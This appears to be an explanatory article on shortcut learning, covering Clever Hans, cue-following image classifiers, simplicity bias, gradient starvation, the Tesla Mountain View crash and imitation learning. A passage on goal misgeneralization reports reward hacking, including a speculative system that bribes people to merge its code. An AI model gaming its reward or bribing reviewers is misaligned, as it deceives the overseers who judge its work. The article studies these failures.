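# Learned systems that follow a salient cue instead of the goal it marks

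## What does it mean to follow a cue instead of the goal?

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples or rewards, not from rules that someone has written out. Sometimes it learns to respond to a feature that accompanied the thing its designers cared about. For example, a program meant to recognise cows may respond to the grass in the background instead. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave this pattern its usual name, shortcut learning. They used the term to group failures that researchers had studied separately, under labels such as "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect", which is named after a horse.

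### The horse and the questioner

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, was showing audiences a horse named Hans that answered sums by tapping its hoof. Hans also appeared to read, spell, name musical notes and know the calendar. A commission of thirteen men watched him that September and found no trickery. They were right that nobody was signalling on purpose, but their finding did not rule out unintentional signals.

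The decisive experiments followed in October and November. In *Clever Hans*, the English edition of his 1907 German book, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1911) described giving the horse the same kinds of problem with a questioner who knew the answer and with one who did not. With number cards, Hans tapped correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 tests when he did not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the sum.

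To find out why Hans needed the questioner, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not, so he was relying on something he saw. Pfungst then watched von Osten closely and found the signal. After posing a problem, the questioner leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right count, the questioner unknowingly jerked his head up very slightly, and Hans stopped.

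Pfungst also ran tests in which his signal conflicted with the correct answer. In one, he asked for 3 plus 4 but deliberately kept leaning forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14 times. Twenty-six tests of this sort gave similar results.

Pfungst also reconstructed how the habit had formed, though he had not seen it happen. The wooden pins, counting balls and spoken words kept changing during lessons. Only von Osten's movement regularly came just before the horse got a piece of carrot. Von Osten was therefore training the horse to watch his head while he thought he was rewarding arithmetic.

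### Cows, grass and fifty awkward photographs

The *intended target* is what the designers want a system to detect, do or pursue. For Hans, it was the sum. A *cue* is a feature that accompanies the target in training but is not the target, like the jerk of the head. A *conflict case* is a situation in which the cue and the target indicate different answers, and *cue-following* is behaviour that tracks the cue in such cases. For example, Hans faces a conflict case if he is asked for three plus four and the questioner keeps leaning forward until the fourteenth tap. Most of his public performances were not conflict cases, so thousands of spectators could watch him without learning how he did it.

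The standard illustration in machine learning is a cow on grass. Suppose someone collects 1,000 photographs, half of them showing a cow, to train a program that answers "cow" or "no cow". Cows mostly stand in fields, so grass and cow agree in 950 of the photographs and conflict in 50:

| | Grass | No grass |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 475 | 25 |
| No cow | 25 | 475 |

A program that detects only grass is wrong on the 50 conflict cases and right on the other 950 photographs. Developers usually test on photographs from the same source, which have the same mix, so this program scores 95% overall despite scoring 0% on the conflict cases. A mediocre cow-detector that does look for cows but errs at random on one photograph in twenty also scores 95% overall. It gets 47 or 48 of the 50 conflict cases right, but developers can't distinguish it from the grass-detector by overall score.

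The accuracy of a pure cue-follower is the share of test cases in which the cue and the target agree. In the training data, that share is called the cue's *predictivity*, and here it is 95%. If the program is used somewhere with more beaches, where half the photographs are conflict cases, its accuracy falls to 50% even though the program hasn't changed. A difference between the situations in training and those in use is called a *distribution shift*.

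Real systems rarely rely on the cue alone. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports a test of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water or land. CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds over water and 70.1% of those over land, and 99.1% of landbirds over land and 90.5% of those over water. A model that used only the background would have scored near zero on the mismatched pictures, so CLIP was clearly using the bird as well. Researchers often report the lowest of these figures, here 70.1%, as the *worst-group accuracy*, because an average hides it.

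*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) includes the famous cow pictures, which show a commercial tagging service's output for three photographs. The service tagged a cow in a pasture as "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but its top five tags for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no cow. These pictures illustrate the problem but prove less than people tend to assume. The paper's measurements were of distribution shift in automatic wildlife cameras. A classifier erred on 19% of pictures from camera sites in its training data and 41% of pictures from new sites. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and 20%, so the error still more than doubled at new sites with most of the scenery gone. A fall in accuracy after a shift is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that a model follows any particular cue.

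The same doubt applies to a newer collection, CounterAnimal. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as a set of real photographs of 45 kinds of animal, some in their usual surroundings and some in unusual ones, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP models do markedly worse on the photographs with unusual surroundings, but *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that backgrounds alone cannot explain the gap. One way to avoid this problem is to construct the images, as *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) does by pairing each of 33 kinds of object with every background on a fixed list, so that no background is associated with a particular kind of object.

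### Who decides which feature is the cue?

Which part of a photograph is the cue and which is the target depends on the task. In an example from *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the background is a distraction when the task is to sort birds by their bodily features, but when the task is to sort them by habitat, the background is what matters and the bird is the distraction. The paper therefore calls a correlation *spurious* when it links the answer to a feature that is irrelevant to solving the task as intended, and a shortcut appears once a model relies on that correlation. Some of these correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds do live near water. Others come from how people gathered the data, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures.

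Statisticians use "spurious" more strictly, for a correlation without causation. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the research literature and found very few papers that relied on that meaning. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it failed on new data, because a person would not have used it, or because using it would do harm. A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses and not in another. For example, the moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a program could predict tides from brightness reasonably well even though brightness doesn't cause them. Saying that a model follows a cue instead of the goal is a claim about what its designers wanted, and the claim is unclear if they were unclear about what they wanted.

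### How the systems learn

A *classifier* sorts inputs into categories. Its developers start with labelled examples and a program with many adjustable numbers. The program guesses a label, a formula measures how wrong the guess was, and the training procedure shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the guesses fit the labels. No one tells the program what defines a category such as "cow", and, as Bell and Wang point out, infinitely many rules fit a fixed set of examples perfectly.

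A *reinforcement learning agent* learns from a numerical reward instead of from labels. It takes actions in an environment, often a game or a simulation, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The result is a *policy*, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The reward can shape the policy only through situations the agent encountered during training.

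Some goals, such as helpfulness, are hard to write down as a reward, so developers ask people which of two answers is better and train a *reward model* to score the preferred answer higher. They then train a language model by reinforcement learning, using those scores as the reward. The reward model may learn to give higher scores for a cue that good answers tend to have, such as length, and the language model may then learn to produce more of it.

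### Four failures that look alike

When a system does badly somewhere new, there are at least four things that may have gone wrong.

In a *capability failure*, the system stops acting competently towards any goal. For example, a touch typist at a keyboard with an unfamiliar layout produces gibberish that serves nobody's purposes.

A classifier that follows a cue is still skilled, but it applies that skill to the wrong feature. Similarly, a hospital visitor who assumes that everyone in a white coat is a doctor is usually right, but occasionally mistakes a pharmacist for one.

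In *goal misgeneralization*, a system trained with a correct reward stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a digital assistant that learned to arrange its user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, it keeps booking tables even though it knows she would prefer a video call.

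In *reward hacking*, the system pursues the reward it was given, but that reward is flawed. For example, if a call centre pays its staff for each call they close, some of them will hang up on difficult customers.

A system can learn a wrong goal from correct feedback. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a toy flight-booker that scores each flight by weighting its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and searches for weights that reproduce Alice's past choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. She chooses among a non-stop night flight at cost 7, a one-stop night flight at cost 4 and a one-stop day flight at cost 8. Under her weights, these flights score −10, −12 and −13, so she takes the non-stop flight. The weights +1, −5 and +2 give scores of 9, 1 and 3, and so select the same flight. The other choice in the example also fits both sets of weights. But an assistant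 that learns the wrong set will favour an expensive night flight when several non-stop flights are available.

A single agent can fail in more than one of these ways. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in a hidden order and had learned to do this by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided obstacles as it followed, and collected penalty after penalty. It could observe those penalties, and none of its rewards had ever been for following. This second failure was worse, since an agent that stood still or wandered at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and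 colleagues (2021), whose game-playing agent ran past the coin it was supposed to collect, conclude more generally that incompetence risks accidents, while a competent agent with a wrong goal can steer into arbitrarily bad situations.

Making an agent more capable does not correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of its environment and a learned estimate of reward. Improving the model of the environment should reduce capability failures, but if the reward estimate is skewed, it can also make the agent better at achieving the wrong goal.

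These categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Shah and colleagues are willing to say that a classifier that labels any snowy picture as a wolf has the goal of detecting snow. Langosco and colleagues are warier, because ability and goal are hard to separate in a classifier. In an agent, the two correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works and understanding what earns reward. It seems better to keep the word "goal" for systems that act, since saying the wolf classifier has a goal adds nothing to saying that it detects snow.

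Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization can also be hard to tell apart. Shah and colleagues give an example, which they call speculative, of a system that learns from programmers' judgements of its proposed code changes and later bribes people to click the "merge" button. This is reward hacking if the reward was for clicks, but goal misgeneralization if it was for useful code. Both descriptions fit everything that happened in training, because no bribes occurred there. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that a system can have both faults at once, when its goal is poorly specified and then generalizes badly.

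### Conspicuous to whom?

Grass is obvious to both people and image models, but some cues are obvious only to the learner. Even spectators who had learned what kind of movement Hans responded to went away insisting that there was none. Geirhos and colleagues repeat an anecdote about laboratory rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze better than their eyesight should have allowed, but were actually smelling the paint. Image classifiers can also use fine-grained patterns that are almost invisible to people.

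Which cues are salient also depends on the model. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. People sort such pictures by shape, but the network used position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. The network was fully connected, so it could treat each place in the picture differently. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image, could not have used this shortcut. A feature's *availability* is how easily a given model can extract and use it. A cue is salient to a model when it is highly available, whether or not a person would notice it.

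## Why does training settle on the conspicuous cue?

Training reduces a measure of error called the *loss*. If a cue and the intended target agree in every training example, a rule based on the cue gives the same answers as a rule based on the target, so both have the same loss. This is called *underdetermination*, meaning that several rules fit the data equally well.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that at least three rules fit the training pictures of the network that told stars from moons by their position. The rules used shape, position and the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. More pictures of the same kind would also have fitted all three. Which rule the network learns then depends on its *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes some rules easier for it to learn than others. The architecture, loss function and optimisation procedure all contribute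 to this bias.

### A cue that counts nine times as much

*Logistic regression* is a classifier simple enough to work through by hand. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means "yes" and a negative score means "no".

Suppose a target feature is +1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", and a cue is +3 and −3 in the same cases. Both features always predict the right answer, but the cue is larger in magnitude, a bit like a background that fills more of the picture than the animal does.

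The *margin* is the size of the score, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Every training example here has a margin of T + 3C, where T is the weight on the target and C is the weight on the cue. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), so any two pairs of weights with the same margin have the same loss, however differently they treat a conflict case:

| Weight on target | Weight on cue | Margin in training | Loss | Margin in a conflict case |
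|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.000045 | 10 |
| 0 | 3⅓ | 10 | 0.000045 | −10 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 0.000045 | −8 |

Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly changes them in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each weight changes in proportion to the size of its feature times the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer. That probability starts at one half, so with a step size of 0.1 the first step takes the target's weight to 0.05 and the cue's to 0.15. Later steps are smaller because the probability falls, but they shrink by the same factor for both weights, so the weights stay in the ratio 1 to 3.

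The cue's values are also three times as large, so it contributes nine times as much to the score. In a conflict case, the margin is T − 3C = T − 9T = −8T. The model gets every conflict case wrong after the first step, and further training makes it more confident in those wrong answers.

Gradient descent favors the cue because it tends to find small weights. To reach a margin of 1, a model needs a weight of 1 if it uses the target alone but only ⅓ if it uses the cue alone. The smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1 are called the *max-margin solution*. Here, measured by the square root of the sum of their squares, the smallest weights are 0.1 on the target and 0.3 on the cue, again a ratio of 1 to 3. If a developer rescaled the cue to ±1 before training, the two weights would be equal and every conflict case would be a tie.

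### Availability against predictivity

In this example the cue and the target are equally predictive, but the cue is more available because its values are larger. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied predictivity and availability separately. They generated each training example from two hidden numbers, one for the target and one for the cue. The sign of the target number indicated the right label 90% of the time. They varied the cue number's rate from just above 50% to 90%.

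They then spread both numbers over 100 input values and made the cue more available, either by multiplying it by a constant or by passing the target through extra layers of a random network. A model had to undo this scrambling before it could use the target. Even an ideal statistical classifier would use the cue to some extent in such data, so they measured how much more a model relied on the cue than the ideal classifier would.

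When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the cue was available enough, they relied on it more than on the target even though it was less predictive. This bias toward the more available feature was larger in deeper networks. Linear models had almost none, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced one. A mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks gave a matching result. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of availability and a quantity that rises with predictivity, so a large enough advantage in availability can outweigh a disadvantage in predictivity.

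Linear models showed almost no bias in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, but logistic regression, which is also linear, followed the cue in every conflict in the worked example. The difference comes from the data. Hermann and colleagues used noisy features, so no weights classified every example correctly and the loss had a single lowest point. A linear model that reaches this point can compensate for an amplified feature by giving it a proportionately smaller weight. In the worked example, both features are always right and the loss has no single lowest point, so the outcome depends on the path that gradient descent takes.

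Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to classify pictures containing a circle and a square, whose colours both indicated the label. The network was biased towards the larger object even when that object's colour was less predictive. They also trained it on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour all improved its accuracy on birds in unusual surroundings, such as waterbirds on land. The photograph results are more persuasive for real systems because the researchers changed the background's availability directly and the network's behaviour changed with it.

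### Why colour beats orientation

Some features are hard to use because they require a complicated calculation. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment that Harshay Shah and colleagues published in 2020. Each image paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Both halves always indicated the right class, but the networks used only the digit, and swapping the photograph for another did not change their answers. Larger networks and several standard methods for improving robustness gave the same result. Researchers call this tendency to rely on the simpler feature *simplicity bias*.

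In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared four features at once, using simple drawings that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. In the training set these features always changed together, so any one of them was enough to get every answer right. The researchers then tested the networks on drawings that mixed the features in new combinations, to see which feature the networks' answers depended on.

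The researchers trained three quite different types of network, ten times each from different random starting weights. All of them relied on colour, which matched close to 100% of their answers. Two types ignored the other features, while the third, a ResNet, also made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers left colour out of the matching features, the networks relied on size instead. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age.

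Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by *descriptional complexity*, the length of the shortest program that would compute a feature. No one can calculate this exactly, so they instead looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn to label the drawings by each feature with under 1% error on its training set. Colour took about 1,200 parameters (adjustable numbers), size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The ResNet's preferences follow the same order.

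The proposed explanation is that training favours simpler functions because more sets of weights produce them. Earlier theoretical work suggests that if someone chose a network's weights at random, the chance of getting any particular function would fall steeply as the function became more complex. Far more sets of weights should then use colour than orientation, so training is more likely to arrive at one that uses colour.

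To test this, Scimeca and colleagues randomly shifted the weights of networks that already used a given feature, then retrained them on the ambiguous drawings. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large shifts, while those that had used another feature increasingly switched to colour as the shifts grew. However, shape was more robust than size by this measure, the reverse of their order in the other two rankings. The parameter counts also measure a feature's complexity for a ResNet, which may differ from its complexity for other learners.

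### Why the target may stay unlearned

*Gradient starvation* is an explanation of why a network that learns the cue first often doesn't go on to learn the target. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength.

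The worked example shows the basic mechanism. Each training step is proportional to the probability the model still gives to the wrong answer. That probability falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.0067 at a margin of 5. If the cue alone has raised the margin to 5, each step changes the target's weight about 75 times less than it did at the start. A feature that takes many steps to learn, such as a detector for the shape of a cow, may never develop much.

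Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can get every answer right by following the arrows. Once it does, nothing in its training pushes it to learn chess, although the book contains plenty of information about how to play. Geirhos and colleagues mention a similar effect in animals, called blocking. An animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn that a second signal predicts it equally well.

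Pezeshki and colleagues formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. They proved that this happens between two interacting features of unequal strength in very wide networks that behave almost linearly. Similarly, in the worked example, enlarging the cue from ±1 to ±3 cuts the target's weight in the max-margin solution from 0.5 to 0.1. But the definition describes the model at the end of training, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that Pezeshki and colleagues did not explicitly show the gradients shrinking during training.

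In their most useful experiment, the researchers trained a network to sort 162,000 photographs of celebrities into blond and dark-haired. Only 1,387 showed blond men, so gender was a good cue for hair colour. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% on blond men. The researchers then added a penalty on large scores, which stops the network from reducing its loss by growing ever more confident in one feature. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 83.2%, while overall accuracy fell to 91.6%. The training photographs therefore contained enough information to do much better on blond men, but ordinary training had not used it.

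A second experiment, with coloured digits, is weaker evidence because colour matched the label more often than the digit's shape did in training. Even an ideal statistical learner would have relied on colour when the two disagreed.

### What a few conflict cases change

Suppose the ±3 cue has the wrong sign in 5% of the training examples, like the grass in the cow photographs. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analysed this kind of case in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. The max-margin solution then puts no weight on the cue, because any weight would lower the margin of the conflict cases by as much as it raised the margin of the other examples.

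Gradient descent approaches that solution very slowly. For the loss e^(−margin), which behaves much like the logistic loss but is easier to calculate with, Nagarajan and colleagues' analysis implies that the cue's contribution to the score can never exceed ½ ln(0.95/0.05), or about 1.47, while the target's contribution grows without limit. If training time is the number of steps multiplied by a very small step size, the target's contribution overtakes the cue's at a time of about 7.6, and from then on the model gets every conflict case right. The target's contribution doesn't reach ten times the cue's until a time of about 5.7 million.

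In this example, a few conflict cases are enough to stop the model from following the cue, though the cue still influences it. But 1,387 photographs of blond men were not enough to stop the hair-colour network from following its cue. One likely reason is that real examples have many irrelevant details, which a model can use to memorise the exceptions.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* by adding 298 noise features to a similar problem. The target was ±1 and always right, and the cue was ±10 and right 90% of the time. After training on 1,000 examples, logistic regression got all of them right, including those where the cue and target conflicted. On new examples, it got about 90% right when the two agreed and about 30% right when they conflicted. The model had used the cue for most of the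 training examples and fitted the conflicting ones using their particular noise, which didn't help with new ones.

Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution relies more on the cue than on the target when there are few enough conflict cases, enough noise features and a large enough cue. Under those conditions, following the cue and memorising the exceptions requires smaller weights than using the target. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. Using the target alone gives every example the same margin, while following the cue and memorising exceptions gives unequal margins. The researchers therefore designed loss functions that discourage a margin from growing beyond a set level, which reduced cue-following on several image and text tasks.

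The proportion of conflict cases also affects how much a network relies on the cue, even when the information in the data stays the same. Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset with equal numbers of agreeing and conflicting images, then duplicated the agreeing ones until they outnumbered the conflicting ones by ten to one. Networks trained on this version relied more on the cue than networks trained on the original.

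Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict how much data it takes for a network to switch from the cue to the target. They treat learning as a way of compressing the training labels. The total cost is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, plus the number needed to correct its errors on each example. A complicated rule is worth its cost only if there are enough examples:

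examples needed = extra bits to describe the target rule ÷ bits saved per example

If the target rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the cue and saves 0.1 bits per example, the learner should switch from the cue to the target rule at 10,000 examples. If the cue is never wrong in training, the target rule saves nothing, and more data of the same kind will never cause a switch.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. The dataset sizes at which networks switched between features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes, although the networks switched gradually and the theory describes a sudden change. In some settings, more data moved networks from random guessing or simple cues such as colour to the digit's shape. In others, further data moved them from shape to the watermarks, which were complicated to learn and more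 predictive in training but unreliable elsewhere.

### What the theories do not predict

None of this work lets researchers predict from a new training set which cue a model will follow. Researchers estimated the complexity or availability of features they had already thought of, usually by training networks on them. In Scimeca and colleagues' experiment with faces, ethnicity, gender and age together could not account for the networks' accuracy, which suggests that the networks were also using something nobody had labelled.

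Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and a few green, regardless of the animal, so a developer checking for suspicious correlations would probably have found no problem with the tint. Yet a network trained on these photographs lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy when all the test photographs were green. The researchers traced the failure to a correlation between the label and a component of the difference between the colour channels, which a person would not see.

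The theories also differ in what they count as a shortcut, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Most of the theorems apply to linear models or very wide networks, and often to just two features. Marty and colleagues assume that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features, whereas real networks blend them.

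Conclusions about these classifiers extend only by further inference to a language model, or to an agent in a maze that must choose between a colour and a shape. An agent's behaviour affects which situations it learns from, and two training runs that differ only in their random seed can turn out differently. Even for the simplest classifiers, Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains these failures, and that a remedy for one mechanism may not work on another.

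## What marks have driving and medical systems followed?

Most of the experiments on why training favours a cue used data that researchers had built or rearranged. Driving and medicine provide cases closer to real use, where it is harder to tell what a system was responding to. The best-known driving case is a fatal crash in which a car followed painted lines out of its lane.

### The crash at Mountain View

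On the morning of March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, in the second lane from the left. Its driver had switched on Autopilot, which combined cruise control with a lane-keeping system called Autosteer. Just ahead, the leftmost lane split off as an exit. A *gore* separated the two lanes, a paved wedge with a painted line along each side and a concrete barrier at the far end.

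Wagman (2020), in *Tesla crash*, reported what investigators found in the car's logs:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 to 6 seconds | The car followed another vehicle at a distance of about 83 feet |
| 5.9 seconds | Autosteer steered left, towards the gore |
| About 5 seconds | Autosteer lost the lane lines it had been tracking and began to follow lines to the left |
| 3.9 seconds | The car no longer detected a vehicle ahead and sped up from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75 |
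| 3.5 seconds | The car was nearly centred in the gore and was tracking the painted lines on both sides of it |
| 0 seconds | The car hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier at about 71 mph |

The car gave no collision warning and did not brake automatically. The driver, Walter Huang, neither braked nor steered away, and he died in hospital.

The US National Transportation Safety Board gave a two-part probable cause in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*. Autopilot steered the car into the gore "due to system limitations", and the driver did not respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. The board added that Tesla's monitoring of driver engagement was ineffective. An earlier collision had damaged the crash cushion, which made the driver's injuries worse.

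The investigators could not determine exactly why the car steered left, but they thought faded lines, bright sunshine and the vehicle ahead had probably all contributed. The Truth About Cars' *Hold the Line* (2018) noted from street-level images that the left line of Huang's lane was faded and half missing near the barrier. But according to the logs, the car first steered left almost a second before Autosteer lost the lane lines, so losing them may not have started the turn.

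In *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?*, Wagman (2020) reported that Huang had told his wife and brother that the car had repeatedly steered towards the gore at this spot. The logs confirmed one such episode, on February 27, when Autosteer turned the wheel 6 degrees towards the gore. Two seconds later the wheel turned back the other way. Huang's hands were on the wheel that time.

### Designed and learned proxies

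A *proxy* is something a system can measure that stands in for the intended target. Autosteer's intended target was keeping the car in its lane, and its proxy was a position midway between two painted lines. The gore also lies between two painted lines, so 3.5 seconds before the crash the car was doing well by the proxy even though it was outside its lane.

However, engineers chose this proxy, rather than training. They built the lane-keeping system to use lane lines, which is sensible on most roads. Training helped the system recognise lines in camera images, but even a perfect line detector would have found the lines along the gore, because they were real lines. The detector may also have had a learned fault, such as detecting fresh paint more readily than faded paint, but the investigators did not identify one. The Mountain View crash is therefore a clear case of a system following a mark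 instead of the goal, but weak evidence that training produces such systems.

Developers know about a designed proxy because they wrote it, so they can add to it or replace it. After the crash, Tesla released software that was meant to recognise faded lines better and to warn a driver whose hands were off the wheel sooner if it found no valid line or an unusual one. Another update checked whether there was drivable space ahead, so the car could brake without relying on lane markings. A learned proxy is not written down anywhere, so developers have to suspect that it exists before they can change it.

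### Copying the last action

In *imitation learning*, a network learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert could observe, then takes the actions it predicts. Nobody specifies which observations should matter, so any proxy the network uses is learned.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light, although the light is an effect of braking. On the road it would brake only when the light was already on. A network with the dashboard masked out would have to watch for pedestrians instead. People sometimes retell this example as an experiment, but it is only an illustration.

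The same problem can occur without a light, because people tend to keep doing what they were just doing. If a system records a driver ten times a second and she presses or releases the brake once every five seconds, her action matches her previous one in 49 out of 50 recordings. A network that copies the previous action is therefore 98% accurate without using any information about the road. When the network is driving, the previous action is its own, so if it starts with the brake on, it never releases the brake.

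De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, they printed a symbol for the previous action in a corner of the screen. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without this extra information. Both kinds of network predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. When the networks acted for themselves, those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the networks with the extra information predicted the expert's actions better than the others but played worse.

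As evidence from more realistic driving, de Haan and colleagues reproduced results that Wang and colleagues had obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network saw where the car had recently been and the other did not:

| | With motion history | Without motion history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-back data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
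| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The pattern is the same as in Pong, although the collision counts varied so much that their ranges overlap. The game also doesn't show what the network used from the history, whereas in the Atari experiments the only difference was the printed symbol.

Some researchers blame feedback instead. They argue that a network's small errors lead it into situations the expert never encountered, where it makes larger errors. That happens in imitation learning with or without a cue, so it does not explain why adding a symbol to the screen makes the network perform worse. But the two explanations overlap, because the symbol only becomes misleading once it shows the network's own actions.

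De Haan and colleagues propose creating cases where the cue and the goal conflict. They hide a random selection of a network's inputs during training so that it learns to work with any subset. To find the right subset, they either let the network act and measure its reward, or ask the expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions. In the dashboard example, an expert shown a lit brake light and an empty road would not brake.

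Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, say the problem still has no general solution. Researchers have separate fixes for cars that treat being stopped as a cue to stay stopped, for policies that repeat their last action and for several other cases, but no one has shown that a fix for one works on another. The alternative is to keep asking an expert for corrections while the system runs, which is expensive.

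Guo and colleagues found a version of the problem that more data would not fix. They wanted a small network to correct a large robot model whose weights they could not change. If the large model proposes turning a joint to 10 degrees and a human operator takes over and turns it to 12, the small network should learn to add 2. But if it receives the 10 as an input, it can subtract the 10 exactly and must then work out the 12 from the camera images. The researchers proved that this is equivalent to learning the whole task from the operator's few corrections, which makes the large model useless.

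To solve this, they withheld the proposed action from the small network. With two hours of human data, the robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%. The 10.0% figure is for the uncorrected robot, so the increase does not measure how much withholding the action contributed. The proof also assumes that the small network could learn any function, which no real network can.

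### Route points, commands and speed

Many recent driving systems are *end-to-end planners*, in which one trained model turns camera images into a planned path. The planner also needs an input that indicates where the passenger wants to go. Developers often use a *target point*, a set of coordinates further along the route.

In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) studied planners that rely too heavily on the target point. They trained a planner in the CARLA driving simulator to imitate a program with full knowledge of the simulated world. When the target point was in the next lane or inside an obstacle, the planner steered hard towards it and ignored other cars and obstacles. This happened in clear weather and light traffic, so poor visibility was not the reason.

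Earlier researchers had blamed a weak representation of the scene, but the bias remained when Nguyen and colleagues strengthened that representation. They give two other explanations. First, a single point does not specify how to reach it, for instance when to change lanes, and heading straight for it was usually close to correct in the training data. Second, the planner received the point at a late stage, through a small component that could do little to combine it with information about the scene. In the terms used for image classifiers, the target point was both highly predictive and highly available.

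The researchers removed the small component and supplied the target point alongside the scene information. The planner's score on long routes, which combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, rose from 34.1 to 40.7. Supplying the previous and next points as well raised it to 42.1, an increase small enough to be chance, although results on a second benchmark with short routes also improved. However, the planner strayed from its route more often, because it no longer used the shortcut of snapping back towards the target point, which had been correcting some of its other mistakes.

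Driving planners can also make too little use of their navigation commands. *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that replacing a planner's commands, such as "left" or "forward", with random or fixed ones hardly affected its performance. Setting the command to "unknown" worked about as well as giving the right one. Guo and colleagues cite similar findings that some general-purpose robot policies tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction, and that models that take both images and language barely react when researchers alter the wording. One proposed explanation is that the large volume of image data outweighs the few words of instruction.

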